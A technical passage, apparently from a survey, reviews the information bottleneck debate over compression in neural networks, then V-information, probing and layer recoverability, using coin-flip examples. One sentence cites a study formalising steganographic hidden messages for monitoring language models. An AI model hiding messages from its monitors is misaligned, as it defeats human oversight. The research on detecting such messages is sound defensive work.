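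Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the fall to stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights from small random batches of examples. Early in training, different batches produce similar updates. After about 350 epochs, the differences between batches were much larger than the average update, and the weights began to drift almost at random. They argued that this drift pushes the network toward the most disordered state that still fits the labels, where the activations contain as little information as possible about the input. They believed that this was largely why deep networks do not overfit. This fits less well with their own finding that, when they trained on only 5% of the patterns, the compression phase reduced the layers' information about the label and hurt generalisation.

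The vertical axis of the information plane, I(T;Y), is the quantity the recovery test measures, with Y in place of Z, and it behaves as the earlier proofs predict. The first hidden layer, with twelve units, stayed in the upper right corner of the plane throughout training, with full information about both the input and the label. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby remark that in the lower layers even random weights keep most of the information about both. That layer would have passed the recovery test before training.

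In exact arithmetic, every random tanh layer has the full 0.99 bits of information about the label before training, so the rise in the deeper layers came from estimating mutual information with 30 bins. Most of the later argument concerned compression, but the fitting phase has the same problem. The fitting phase matters more for recovery, because a rise in I(T;Z) during training is a fitting phase for the macrovariable.

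Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby recognized part of the problem. They noted that randomly shuffling the input patterns leaves mutual information unchanged, so with a deterministic rule it cannot distinguish a simple function from an essentially random one. To address this, they added noise by treating the output of a sigmoid unit as a probability, which makes the label depend on how far an input is from the decision boundary. But the hidden layers they measured had no noise, and only the binning limited their precision.

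### Tanh against ReLU

In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019), an updated version of a 2018 conference paper, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues first reproduced the two phases with the original code. They then replaced tanh with ReLU, which has no upper limit. With 100 bins between the lowest and highest activation of the whole training run, the information about the input rose steadily in every ReLU layer. On MNIST, with a larger network and a kernel-density estimator, the tanh network again compressed, while the ReLU network compressed only in its final layer, which used sigmoid units.

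A model with one hidden unit shows how binning can create the appearance of compression. The input x is drawn from a standard normal distribution, the unit computes tanh(wx), and the output is sorted into 30 equal bins between −1 and 1. Because the unit is deterministic, the information between the bin and x equals the entropy of the bin, which can be calculated exactly. It is about 1 bit when w is 0.01, 4.9 bits when w is 1, 2 bits when w is 10, and 1.15 bits when w is 100. With a tiny weight, every output is close to zero, and the bin shows only its sign. At w = 1, the outputs spread almost evenly over the bins. With a huge weight, nearly every output is close to −1 or 1, so the bin again shows little more than the sign. Weights usually grow during training, so the binned information for a unit that starts with a small weight rises and then falls, even though the true information between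 x and the unbinned output is infinite at every weight except zero.

When a ReLU unit's output is sorted into bins of fixed width, half the inputs give exactly zero and the other half spread over more bins as the weight grows. Each doubling of a large weight adds about half a bit to the estimated mutual information between input and output, so the estimate never falls.

The rising ReLU curve is no better as a measurement than the falling tanh curve. If the same bins are used for the whole run, a layer whose activations grow will appear to gain information. Saxe and colleagues concluded that such curves mostly reflect the assumptions used to make the information finite.

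They tested the other claims separately:

- **Generalisation.** In deep linear networks, where they could calculate the information exactly under an assumed noise, they found no compression in the setting they studied, and generalisation did not depend on it. They also describe linear networks that compute the same function, and so generalise identically, but have different amounts of information about the input once one adds the same noise to each.
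- **Random batches.** Training on the whole dataset at every step removes the randomness between batches. The compression was about the same. Networks that did not compress also went through the shift from consistent to noisy updates, so the shift does not cause compression.
- **Irrelevant inputs.** When part of the input had no bearing on the task, the hidden layers lost information about that part. They did so while they were learning the relevant part, with no separate phase, and their total information about the input could rise throughout.

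The result on irrelevant inputs matters most for recovery because it resembles what Lambrechts and colleagues found in the T-Maze, where estimated information about irrelevant variables fell as information about relevant ones rose. A single curve of I(X;T) can fail to show this selection, so researchers need separate estimates of information about the variable of interest and about irrelevant ones.

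### The reply and the new estimators

The argument began while Saxe and colleagues' conference paper was under review. According to Lorenzen and colleagues, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby responded on the public review site under the title "Data falsifying the claims of this ICLR submission all together", saying that the critics did not know how to estimate mutual information and giving an example of a ReLU network with both the fitting and compression phases. Saxe and colleagues then tried a kernel-density estimator and a nearest-neighbour estimator and still found no compression in ReLU networks.

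Noshad and colleagues (2019) developed an estimator based on dependency graphs, applied it to the disputed ReLU case and observed both fitting and compression. Chelombiev and colleagues, using the adaptive methods described earlier, also found compression in some ReLU layers.

These results support one of the original claims, that a ReLU network can look compressed. They are weaker support for the theory, because each estimator uses its own scale. In the tanh network, the true mutual information between the activations and the input stays at 12 bits throughout training, so any estimator that shows a fall is measuring something else. In a ReLU network the true value can change, since units that output zero merge some inputs, but an estimate with the wrong scale can still rise or fall when the true value does not.

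Bernhard Geiger reviewed the experiments in 2020. According to Lorenzen and colleagues, his table lists six studies that observed a compression phase, six that did not, and nine with mixed results. The mixed group includes Chelombiev and colleagues, Saxe and colleagues, and a study by Gabrié and colleagues of entropy in models of deep networks.

Shwartz-Ziv, who co-wrote the original 2017 paper under a different spelling of his name, also worked with Alexander Alemi on a study of infinite ensembles of infinitely wide networks, where the information is feasible to compute. Lorenzen and colleagues report that this study found no compression phase. Of the four manuscripts listed in Shwartz-Ziv's doctoral dissertation, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), it was the only one that had appeared in a peer-reviewed venue.

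### Clusters of activations

Amjad and Geiger, and also Kolchinsky and colleagues, had observed that I(X;T) is infinite or constant in such deterministic networks. Goldfeld and colleagues concluded that the rises and falls both sides had plotted could not be changes in mutual information. They recomputed the binned estimate for the 12-bit task with several bin sizes. The curves changed with the bin size, and with small bins they flattened out near 8.3 nats, which is the full 12 bits.

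They then used their noisy networks to investigate what the binned curves measured. In a tanh network of the original design, with noise of 0.005, the information in a layer with three units rose until epoch 28 as the activations for different inputs spread out along a curve. Around epoch 80 the activations began to gather into clusters, mostly of inputs with the same label, and the information fell. Later the tanh units saturated and pushed the clusters into opposite corners of the cube of possible activations, which lowered the information further.

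Goldfeld and colleagues repeated the experiment with a penalty that keeps the weight matrices close to orthonormal, so that weights cannot grow enough to saturate the units. Apart from small early fluctuations, the compression disappeared, as did the tight clusters. The penalised network was right on 98% of test inputs, and the original on 97%. The original network's test loss began to rise at about epoch 3,200, while two of its layers were still compressing, but the penalised network's never rose. The one-point difference in accuracy between two networks is slight evidence that compression does harm, and better evidence that a network can generalise without it.

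Activations can also cluster without saturation. A network with linear activations lost information when it projected its activations onto fewer dimensions, although it classified only 89% of test inputs correctly. In a two-neuron example with leaky ReLU, which never saturates, the weights moved so that inputs of one class merged. In ordinary ReLU networks, Goldfeld and colleagues saw almost no compression, probably because the activations gather at zero but can also spread out without limit on the positive side.

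Goldfeld and colleagues also measured clustering without estimating information. They compared the distances between activation vectors from the same class with the distances between vectors from different classes. In a convolutional network trained on MNIST, the two sets overlapped a good deal in the raw pixels and the first two layers. In the later, fully connected layers, they separated after one epoch. Binned entropy could not have shown this separation because it stayed near its maximum in this network.

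This explains how both sides could be right about their curves. As the weights of a tanh network grow, its activations cluster and a binned estimate of mutual information falls. It was a mistake to read that fall as a loss of information, because later layers of a deterministic network still receive the differences within a cluster.

### Networks with exact information

Lorenzen and colleagues tried to settle the question by calculating the mutual information exactly instead of estimating it, using the networks with 256 activation levels described earlier. They trained each design 50 times on the 12-bit task, for 8,000 epochs each time, and averaged the results.

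In the tanh network, only the last hidden layer and the output layer changed much. The last hidden layer gained information about the label, with a small loss partway through, and then lost information about the input. Mutual information in the earlier layers was high from the start and stayed nearly constant. In the ReLU network, no hidden layer compressed, and the last one gained a little information after about 1,800 epochs. The output layer compressed in both networks.

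These results support Saxe and colleagues' claim about ReLU on this task, and show that compression in the tanh network was not only a product of binning. On MNIST, though, a ReLU network compressed slightly when Lorenzen and colleagues narrowed its layers to 16, 8, 4 and 2 units, which also limited its accuracy to about 90%. Wider networks were over 95% accurate but lost no information before the last layer. Lorenzen and colleagues concluded that exact information plane analysis is a limited tool for the networks people normally use.

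Nothnagel and Geiger call these 8-bit estimates unreliable because they may have saturated for lack of data. The objection seems right for MNIST, where the images are a sample from a much larger population. Even the two-unit layer has 65,536 possible states, nearly as many as there are images. The objection is weak for the 12-bit task, because the 4,096 inputs are the whole population. A value near 12 bits is therefore correct, and means that nearly every input has its own pattern of activations.

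Nothnagel and Geiger trained 375 binary networks on the 12-bit task, MNIST, FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, varying the architecture and the weight decay, a penalty on large weights. They measured compression as the drop from the highest value of I(X;T) during training to its average over the last 50 epochs, divided by the highest value. In most experiments, compression was at least 25%.

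That measure favors the theory, as they acknowledge, because it is positive whenever the peak comes before the end of training. In the examples they plot, the peak came at the first epoch, so there was no rise before the fall. In the most extreme case, a network trained on MNIST, the last hidden layer held only slightly more than log₂ 10 bits by the end of training, which suggests that its activations had mostly collapsed to ten patterns, one per digit.

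To test the link with generalisation, they correlated the final I(X;T) with held-out accuracy across the weight decay settings and random starts, separately for each architecture and layer. If compression helps, the correlation should be negative. The table counts their 19 results, where a correlation is clear if its p-value is below 0.05.

| Dataset | Clearly negative (more compressed, more accurate) | Clearly positive (less compressed, more accurate) | Unclear |
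|---|---|---|---|
| 12-bit task | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| MNIST | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| FashionMNIST | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The correlations ranged from −0.76 to 0.86. Nothnagel and Geiger suggest that a layer can have little information about its input either because it has dropped irrelevant detail or because the network has failed to learn. They also show that the sign of the correlation can depend on which weight decay settings are included. In one CIFAR-10 network, stronger decay steadily reduced the information, while accuracy first improved and then got worse. Testing only weak settings would probably have shown that compression helps, while testing only strong ones would have shown the opposite. Two of the four layers on the 12-bit task were wider than Nothnagel and Geiger's own rule allows for reliable estimates.

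### Two studies from 2026

The idea of two phases has since moved to language models. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, report that models first expand their representations during pre-training and then compress them slowly, approaching what they call the bound on optimal compression. They saw this in OLMo2 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, while smaller models struggled to compress late in training. By the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues, the exact information about the prompt almost surely does not fall during training. Conklin and colleagues measure something else, in four steps:

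1. Scale each activation vector to length one, so that only its direction remains.
2. Draw random points on the sphere of possible directions, and give each vector a set of weights over these points, with the highest weights on the points closest to it.
3. Average the weights over all the vectors in a layer and compute the entropy of the result. Then do the same separately for the vectors that share a label, such as the same input token (a word or piece of a word).
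4. Subtract the average entropy within labels from the overall entropy, average over layers, and rescale by the highest possible value.

Before the averaging and rescaling, this quantity is the mutual information between the label and a point drawn at random according to the vector's weights. The drawn point is therefore a noisy measurement of the vector's direction, and a setting called the temperature controls the amount of noise. By the data processing inequality, the point cannot contain more information about the label than the activations do. When the mutual information falls, the direction of the activations reveals less about the input token at that noise level. This may well happen as a model shifts from representing the current token to predicting the next one, but the information can remain in the activations.

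Conklin and colleagues score a model by dividing its information about the output token by its information about the input token, and they count a ratio of 1 as optimal. They say that this bound is looser than the true information bottleneck limit. The ratio cannot exceed 1 if the input X is the whole preceding text, but for most results X is a single token. Because the activations also depend on earlier tokens, they could have more information about the next token than about the current one, which would put the ratio above 1.

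The score is still useful as a description. Conklin and colleagues found that it correlates with performance on six benchmarks across six families of models. A related measure, how much the activations reveal about which responses people prefer, has a correlation of 0.76 with performance across 47 models. These correlations are across different models, so they cannot show that compression improves a model.

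Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) start from the same theory in *What do your logits know?* but do not estimate mutual information. They gave three vision-language models an image and asked for a one-word answer to whether it contained a particular object. They trained linear probes to predict facts about the image from the models' internal states. In synthetic scenes with three to ten objects, the probes predicted the colour, size, material and shape of objects with near-perfect accuracy, including properties and objects that the question did not mention. The probes were less accurate at predicting an object's position.

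Irrelevant information disappeared only when the output became narrow. The two highest logits (a model's scores for possible next tokens) mostly reflected things that change the answer, such as noise added to the image. With more logits, the probes could again predict properties not mentioned in the question. Fedzechkina and colleagues point out that the next question to a general-purpose model is not known in advance, so it is unclear which information is irrelevant.

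The two papers are compatible. An average over noisy readings of direction can fall while a linear probe still recovers dozens of facts from a single state, because the probe can use small, consistent differences that the average obscures. Fedzechkina and colleagues' result is more discouraging for a designed macrovariable. Their models held facts about the image whether or not the question required them, so a variable's presence in a large model does not imply that it is there because of the current task.

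### What follows for a macrovariable

The dispute established that the early curves for deterministic networks measured how tightly the activations clustered, at a resolution the researcher chose. It did not settle whether clustering helps a network generalise, or whether it matters in large networks. When the network itself is noisy or discrete, which makes the information finite, compression sometimes happens, depending on the activation function, width, regularisation and data.

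A binned or noisy estimate of I(T;Z) should be read the same way. If it rises during training, the activations for different values of Z have moved apart relative to the bins or the noise. This change is real and may make Z easier for later layers to use, but the network has not necessarily gained information about Z. Because the designer knows Z for every input, a researcher can also measure the separation more directly by comparing the distances between activations that share a value of Z with the distances between those that don't, as Goldfeld and colleagues did with class labels. This comparison needs no bins, although the result still depends on the scale of each unit.

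The horizontal axis can help as well. Suppose that a layer is deterministic and its activations are discrete, so that I(X;T) is the entropy of T. For any other variable J,

I(T;J) ≤ I(Z;J) + I(X;T) − I(T;Z).

This is because T can carry information about J only through Z or through whatever else T contains, and that remainder has entropy I(X;T) − I(T;Z). In the coin-flip environment, a layer with 1.2 bits about the input and 1 bit about the majority can have at most 0.24 bits about the parity. Finding the majority there would be strong evidence, because the layer has little room for anything else. A layer that copies the flips has 11 bits about the input and 1 bit about the majority, so under the inequality it could also hold the full parity.

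The MNIST network with about ten patterns is close to the informative case. It classified 96.8% of held-out images correctly, so its last hidden layer must carry at least 3.0 of the 3.3 bits of information about the digit. If the layer's total was 3.5 bits, at most half a bit could describe anything else about the image, such as slant or thickness. Nothnagel and Geiger could establish this because the layer had only ten binary units. In a wide layer, or one with ordinary precision, I(X;T) is usually at or near its maximum, so the inequality rules out almost nothing.

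## V-information: counting what a limited reader can extract

Suppose an army intercepts thousands of encrypted messages from its opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, since anyone with the private key could decrypt them. Without the key, the army can predict almost nothing from them. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to argue that mutual information measures the wrong thing for most purposes. With a public-key scheme such as RSA, a reader with unlimited computing time could encrypt every possible message until one matched, and mutual information assumes that every reader can do this. Cryptographers have long defined security against adversaries with limited computing power instead.

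Xu and colleagues do the same for information. They fix a set V of prediction rules that the reader may use, and define V-information as how much seeing the data improves the best prediction those rules allow. As a recovery test, it checks whether a particular kind of reader can get the macrovariable out of the activations, rather than whether the activations determine it.

### The definition

The reader sees the activations T and predicts the macrovariable Z. A rule f takes an activation vector t and returns a probability for each possible value of Z, with f[t](z) the probability it gives to z. A rule must also make a prediction when it sees nothing at all, written f[∅]. The definition has four parts:

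- **Predictive family.** V is a set of such rules with a property called optional ignorance. If any rule in V can output a distribution P, then V also contains a rule that outputs P whatever it sees, including nothing.
- **V-entropy.** H_V(Z) is the lowest average of log₂ 1/f[∅](Z) that rules in V can reach or approach.
- **Conditional V-entropy.** H_V(Z|T) is the lowest average of log₂ 1/f[T](Z) that rules in V can reach or approach.
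- **V-information.** I_V(T→Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z|T).

The average of log 1/f is the log-loss, or cross-entropy. If Z is discrete and the rules can match its overall frequencies, then H_V(Z) = H(Z), and V-information equals the best score a classifier in the family can achieve. The section on neural estimators used such a score as a lower bound on mutual information, but here the best score is itself the quantity of interest.

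Optional ignorance means that seeing the data can never make the reader's predictions worse. Suppose Z is 1 in 90% of cases and is independent of the eleven coin flips. A reader that sees nothing can predict 90% every time, and its average log loss is 0.47 bits. If the reader must use a logistic regression without an intercept when it sees the flips, it gives 50% to the string of eleven zeros whatever its weights are. It therefore cannot predict 90% for every string, and the V-information is negative. An ordinary logistic regression has an intercept, so it can set its other weights to zero and predict 90% every time.

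### Majority and parity again

Let V be the set of logistic regressions on the eleven raw flips. Each reader in V takes a weighted sum of the flips, adds an intercept b, and converts the total u into a probability 1/(1 + e^(−u)).

For the majority, the reader can give every flip the same weight c and set b = −5.5c. The total is then positive exactly when six or more flips are ones. The reader gains 0.58 bits with c = 1 and 0.996 bits with c = 10. The gain approaches 1 bit as c grows, so I_V(X→Z) = 1 bit.

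For the parity J, the V-information is exactly zero. Let s be 1 for strings with odd parity and −1 for strings with even parity. The reader's loss on a string, in nats, is ln(1 + e^(−su)), and we can find the lowest average loss in three steps:

1. The average loss is a convex function of the weights and the intercept, because ln(1 + e^(−v)) curves upward everywhere and su is linear in the weights. If its gradient is zero at some point, that point is a global minimum.
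2. Set all the weights and the intercept to zero, so that the reader always answers 50%. The derivative of the average loss with respect to the weight on flip i is then −½ times the average of s·xᵢ. This average is zero, because for each string with xᵢ = 1 there is a partner that differs only in one other flip and has the opposite parity. The derivative with respect to the intercept is −½ times the average of s, which is zero too.
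3. Always answering 50% is therefore the best any reader in V can do. Its loss is 1 bit, the same as without seeing the flips, so I_V(X→J) = 1 − 1 = 0.

A larger family does not necessarily help. Suppose the reader may also use the product of any two flips, any three, and so on up to ten. It now has 2,047 adjustable numbers, but the average of s times any such product is still zero, so by the same argument the V-information about parity is still exactly 0. If we add one more number, for the product of all eleven flips, the reader can represent any function of the string and the V-information rises to 1 bit.

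We can now put a layer of eleven units between the flips and the reader. Unit k outputs 1 if at least k of the flips are ones, and 0 otherwise. If three flips are ones, the first three units output 1 and the rest output 0. The alternating sum u₁ − u₂ + u₃ − … + u₁₁ is 1 when the number of ones is odd and 0 when it is even, so a logistic reader of this layer can predict the parity with arbitrarily high confidence.

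| Bits | Raw flips | Counting layer |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information with the input | 11 | 2.8 |
| Mutual information with the majority | 1 | 1 |
| Mutual information with the parity | 1 | 1 |
| V-information about the majority (logistic) | 1 | 1 |
| V-information about the parity (logistic) | 0 | 1 |

The layer discards more than eight of the eleven bits in its input, but the reader can now get one bit that it couldn't get before. The mutual information with parity does not change.

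In the table, the raw flips already have 1 bit of V-information about the majority, so finding 1 bit in a later layer is no evidence that the network computed the majority. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg exclude this case by requiring, for a learned world model, that no equally simple function can extract the variable from the raw input. The parity in the counting layer meets this requirement.

### How it compares with mutual information

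If V contains every possible rule, V-information equals mutual information, because an unrestricted reader can match the true probabilities of Z given T and reduce its loss to H(Z|T).

With other families, V-information reduces to other familiar quantities. Suppose Z is a real number, and the reader predicts a normal distribution with a fixed variance of ½ and a mean that is a linear function of the activations T. The log-loss is then the squared error plus a constant, so the V-information in nats is R² times the variance of Z, where R² is the fraction of variance that a linear regression explains. (If Z is a vector, its variance is the sum of the variances of its components.) Unlike mutual information, this value depends on the unit of Z, so measuring a length in centimetres instead of metres multiplies it by 10,000. It can also exceed the mutual information. If Z and T are jointly normal,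 R² is 0.5 and the variance of Z is 100, the V-information is 50 nats and the mutual information is about 0.35 nats. The V-information is so large because the reader's fixed variance is far too small, which makes its predictions without T extremely bad. For a discrete Z and a family that can match the frequencies of its values, V-information never exceeds mutual information.

Like mutual information, V-information is never negative, and it is zero when the two variables are independent. Unlike mutual information, it depends on which variable is used to predict the other. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with one-way functions from cryptography, which are easy to compute and believed to be hard to reverse. If V contains all the rules that run in a reasonable time, the input of such a function has far more V-information about the output than the output has about the input. The difference is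 smaller in the coin-flip example. A logistic reader gets 1 bit about the majority from the string. In the other direction, a reader that sees the majority and predicts each flip separately gets about 0.49 bits about the string, because each flip agrees with the majority about 62% of the time.

V-information also lacks the chain rule, H(A,B) = H(A) + H(B|A). The last section's argument limiting what else a layer can hold besides the majority relied on this kind of algebra, so it does not carry over to V-information in general.

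### Estimating it from samples

To estimate V-information, a researcher trains a model in the family to predict Z from the activations, trains another to predict Z from a blank input, and compares their log-losses on new data. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, estimate it by fine-tuning a language model twice.

Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the estimation error. It applies to the version of the estimate that takes the best rule for the N recorded samples and scores it on those same samples. Suppose every log-probability that a rule in V can output lies between −B and B. Then, with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

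|I_V − Î_V| ≤ 4R_N + 2B√(2 ln(1/δ)/N).

Here R_N is the Rademacher complexity of the family, which measures how well its rules can fit N random labels. It typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N and is larger for families that can memorise more. The second term accounts for the error from using a finite sample, which remains even for a very simple family, and δ sets how often the bound may fail.

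Suppose a reader never gives any value of Z a probability below 1%, so that B is 4.6. With 10,000 samples and 95% confidence, the second term alone is 0.25 nats, or 0.36 bits. This is a loose guarantee for a variable like the majority, which has only 1 bit, and reducing the term to 0.036 bits would take a million samples. The bound for linear readers with normal predictions is even weaker because it contains the square of the activation vector's maximum length, and that length is about 17 for 300 tanh units. With 10,000 samples and a Z between −1 and 1, the bound allows an error of about 20 nats in a quantity that cannot exceed half a nat.

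The guarantee is still better than any available for mutual information without assumptions about the distribution. It improves with the square root of the sample size, and it does not get exponentially worse as the true information or the number of units grows. However, it does not cover whether training finds the best rule in the family. Training usually does for logistic readers, because the loss is convex. This is not assured for large language models, as Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) note in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, a study of how online shop listings have adapted to AI agents.

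Estimates of V-information also vary around zero when the true value is zero. *Data Checklist* (Zhang, Behzad and colleagues, 2024), which uses V-information to look for flaws in datasets, therefore treats any estimate below 0.01 bits as zero by default. Smaller samples would need a larger margin.

### Xu and colleagues' experiments

The experiment closest to the recovery test uses 10,000 videos, each with 20 frames showing two moving handwritten digits. The reader is an image model that predicts one frame from another. When the digits moved with some randomness, V-information fell as the frames got further apart. Xu and colleagues linked the frames into a tree that maximised the total V-information, and the tree put them in the correct order. They then made the motion deterministic, which gave every pair of frames the same mutual information, so mutual information could not order them. V-information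 could still order frames that were fewer than nine steps apart.

The other experiments compare V-information with estimates of mutual information as practical tools:

- They generated data from known trees of 7 to 20 variables, each with ten dimensions, and tried to reconstruct the trees from samples. In one of these simulations, V-information with normal predictions needed only about 100 samples. Trees built with InfoNCE, NWJ and MINE, using the same network architecture, had more wrong edges across all sample sizes, and InfoNCE was the best of the three.
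- From 660 measurements of 20 simulated genes, they tried to infer which genes regulate which others. Readers that used third-degree polynomials beat four standard estimators of mutual information, including kernel-density and nearest-neighbour ones. The task suits V-information because regulation has a direction.
- They trained representations to hide a sensitive attribute, such as gender, from one family of readers, and then tried other families on them. In one case a small neural network could still predict the attribute with an AUC of 0.857 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

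The last result is a reason for caution about negative recovery tests. A V-information near zero shows that one family of readers cannot extract the variable, but another family may extract it easily.

### Does it violate the data processing inequality?

The V-information about parity rose from 0 to 1 bit when the flips passed through the counting layer. Xu and colleagues, Ethayarajh and colleagues, and Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) describe this kind of increase as a violation of the data processing inequality. But Zhang and colleagues, who include Ethayarajh, write that there is no violation, because processing makes existing information more usable without creating new information.

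The disagreement is mostly about words. The data processing inequality is a theorem about mutual information, so no example with another quantity can contradict it. V-information does not obey a similar inequality. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017), an introduction to information theory, already notes that processing can make computations tractable even though it never adds information. *Use and usability* (2026), a paper about what scientists mean by "representation", makes the same distinction, stating that processing can at best preserve information but can increase how much of it is usable.

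A version of the data processing inequality holds when the family of readers can already do the processing itself. If a layer only multiplies its input by a matrix, any logistic reader of its output is equivalent to a logistic reader of its input, so the layer can't raise the V-information. If V-information rises for a linear reader, the layer must have applied a nonlinear operation.

There is also a more substantial objection. In a blog post, lydianottingham accepts the examples but argues that information enters through the choice of processing function. Her target is a counterexample from Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*. An agent sees numbers drawn from a distribution with an unknown mean, and processing subtracts the true mean from each number, which makes them more useful to the agent. But the agent did not know the mean, so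 the function supplied it. She makes the same point about learned representations, since a network's weights come from large amounts of data that do not appear in the equations. (She adds that she has no training in the field.)

She is right about the unknown mean. Her objection works less well for RSA, where a reader with the public key can check any guess by encrypting it, so decryption adds only computation. Her point explains why a rise in V-information is worth measuring in the recovery test. The counting layer made parity readable because someone chose thresholds that suit it. In a trained network, training sets the weights, so if a variable is easier to read than it was in the input and than it is with random weights, training is probably the reason.

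The comparison with random weights is necessary because an untrained layer can raise V-information too. Take 2,048 tanh units with random weights and biases. With probability one, the activation vectors of the 2,048 strings are linearly independent, so a weighted sum of the units can take any desired value on each string. A logistic reader can then get 1 bit about the parity, the majority, or any other variable that divides the strings in half. With only 300 units, a counting argument due to Thomas Cover shows that a logistic reader can get the full bit for fewer than one in 10²⁰⁰ of these variables, although an untrained layer has 1 bit of mutual information with every one of them. Passing a V-information test by accident is therefore much harder than passing a mutual information test, at least for a variable that is not already easy to read from the input.

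Pimentel and Cotterell object instead that V-information ignores how much data the reader has learned from. Their measure, Bayesian mutual information, is the gain of an agent that starts with a prior belief and has seen N labelled examples. It approaches V-information as N grows and can be negative when N is small. In their tests with very little data, the agent did worse using representations from the language model BERT than guessing from the overall label frequencies. The reader that memorised parities in the section on neural estimators shows the same dependence on sample size. Choosing the sample size, like choosing the family, is part of designing the test, and the next section covers both.

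### Comparing two networks

The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts that different networks converge on similar summaries, and V-information makes that claim easier to state. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, study stitching, which means training a small map from one network's activations into the later layers of another. They prove that any loss the best such map adds equals the usable information that the second network's activations have beyond the first's. They also show that similarity depends on the reader, since two representations that differ for a restricted reader can be equivalent for a more flexible one. For example, the raw flips and the counting layer differ by a full bit of usable information about parity for a logistic reader, but not at all for an unrestricted one. A claim that two networks have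 converged therefore has to specify the reader.

### One input at a time

V-information is an average, and Ethayarajh and colleagues split it into contributions from single cases. The pointwise V-information of a case (t,z) is

PVI(t→z) = log₂ g′[t](z) − log₂ g[∅](z),

where g′ is the best rule in V that sees the activations and g is the best rule that sees nothing. The average over all cases is I_V(T→Z). A single case can be negative, which means that seeing t made the reader less confident in the right answer.

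Suppose a logistic reader of the raw flips cannot use weights greater than 1. Its V-information about the majority is 0.58 bits. The reader gets 0.99 bits on the string of eleven ones but only 0.32 bits on a string with six ones, where the vote is close. In a recovery test, breaking V-information down by input like this could show that a network represents Z well in common situations and badly in rare ones.

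Ethayarajh and colleagues applied V-information to language datasets. In three of them, the held-out examples that a BERT model got right averaged 2.5 to 3.0 bits more pointwise V-information than those it got wrong. Some of the lowest-scoring examples had wrong labels. When a model began to overfit, V-information fell noticeably while accuracy hardly changed, because the model assigns less probability to correct answers before it starts giving wrong ones.

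### Recoverability in nine image networks

*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) applies V-information to hidden messages. It treats a text as containing a hidden message if the text improves decisions more for a reader who knows the code than for a comparable reader who does not.

The other study compares trained weights with random ones. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, ask how much of its own input each layer keeps in readable form. They examined nine convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. A convolutional layer applies the same filters to one small patch of its input at a time, so they could work with patches:

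1. Take one input patch from each of 40,000 images for fitting and from each of 8,000 other images for testing.
2. Compute the layer's output for each patch.
3. Fit a linear decoder that reconstructs the patch from the output, and record its R² on the test patches. They call this recoverability.
4. Do the same with random weights in that layer.

Because the decoder is linear, recoverability is close to the linear version of V-information, with the input in place of Z. In seven of the nine networks, the recoverability of layers whose filters cover more than one position fell from about 1.0 at the start of the network to between 0.1 and 0.4 at the end. The best predictor of recoverability was how much a layer compresses its input. When the number of directions that account for 98% of the variance in its input patches was smaller than the number of output channels, recoverability was close to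 1 at any depth.

Training changed average recoverability little and usually lowered it. Trained weights had a lower average than random ones in eight of the nine networks, with differences from −0.103 in AlexNet to +0.006 in ResNet18. Four of the nine differences were smaller than 0.01, which Spiridonov and colleagues regard as too small to rely on. Larger effects within a network can also cancel out in the average. SqueezeNet's average difference was −0.006, but trained weights did better by 0.167 in the layers that reduce the number of channels and worse by 0.130 in those with larger filters.

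In the last layer of a VGG16 network, recoverability was 0.98 after training on CIFAR-10 and 0.75 after training on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes. With random weights in the layer being tested, the average gap between the two networks was almost exactly the same (0.123 against 0.124), so the gap came from the inputs to the layers rather than from what the tested layers had learned. Only the tested layer had random weights, so this is a narrower baseline than a completely untrained network.

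Wider, nonlinear decoders recovered more, and in layers that compress their input they were still improving at the largest size tested. The decoders also failed two checks that Spiridonov and colleagues had set in advance. However, the difference between trained and random weights had the same sign for the linear and widest decoders in 18 of 20 cases, so the comparison is more reliable than the values themselves.

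Recoverability can disagree with mutual information even when both are calculated exactly. Spiridonov and colleagues modelled the patches of four ResNet18 layers as normally distributed and added noise to the outputs, which let them calculate both. In three of the layers, trained filters had less mutual information with the input than random filters at every noise level (for example, 206 bits against 261). In two of those layers, the trained filters still had higher recoverability when the noise was low. R² gives most weight to the directions in which the input varies most, while mutual information counts every direction that stands out from the noise.

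For the same reason, a layer can have high recoverability without keeping a macrovariable in readable form. Suppose a linear layer takes the eleven flips and subtracts their average from each one. A linear decoder can reconstruct the flips from the layer's output with an R² of 10/11, or about 0.91. The output has 0.999 bits of mutual information with the majority, since the only strings that give the same output are all zeros and all ones. But the subtraction removes the total, which a logistic reader needs, and the convexity argument used for the parity also shows that the output's V-information about the majority is 0.

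## Choosing the probe, the baseline and the sample size

V-information counts only what a chosen family V of readers can extract, so the hard part of the recovery test becomes choosing V. Researchers rarely know in advance how a network would encode a macrovariable, so they can't tell which family is right. In practice, they choose a probe (a model trained on frozen activations to predict the variable), a baseline to compare its score with, and a number of training examples. A bad choice of any of the three can let a network pass the test without having recovered the variable.

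### Probes that are too strong or too weak

A strong probe can compute the variable itself. A logistic probe gets no information about the parity from the eleven raw flips, but a probe with one hidden layer of eleven threshold units can build the counting layer from the last section and read the parity from that. This larger probe scores 1 bit even on a layer that only copies its input, so the score reflects the probe's ability rather than the layer's.

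A weak probe can miss a variable that the network goes on to use. Suppose one unit, a, holds the first flip, and another, b, holds the parity of the other ten. The parity of all eleven is 1 exactly when a and b differ. A logistic probe on these two units recovers 0 bits about it, by the same convexity argument as before. Yet the next layer can compute it with only two ReLU units, as max(a − b, 0) + max(b − a, 0).

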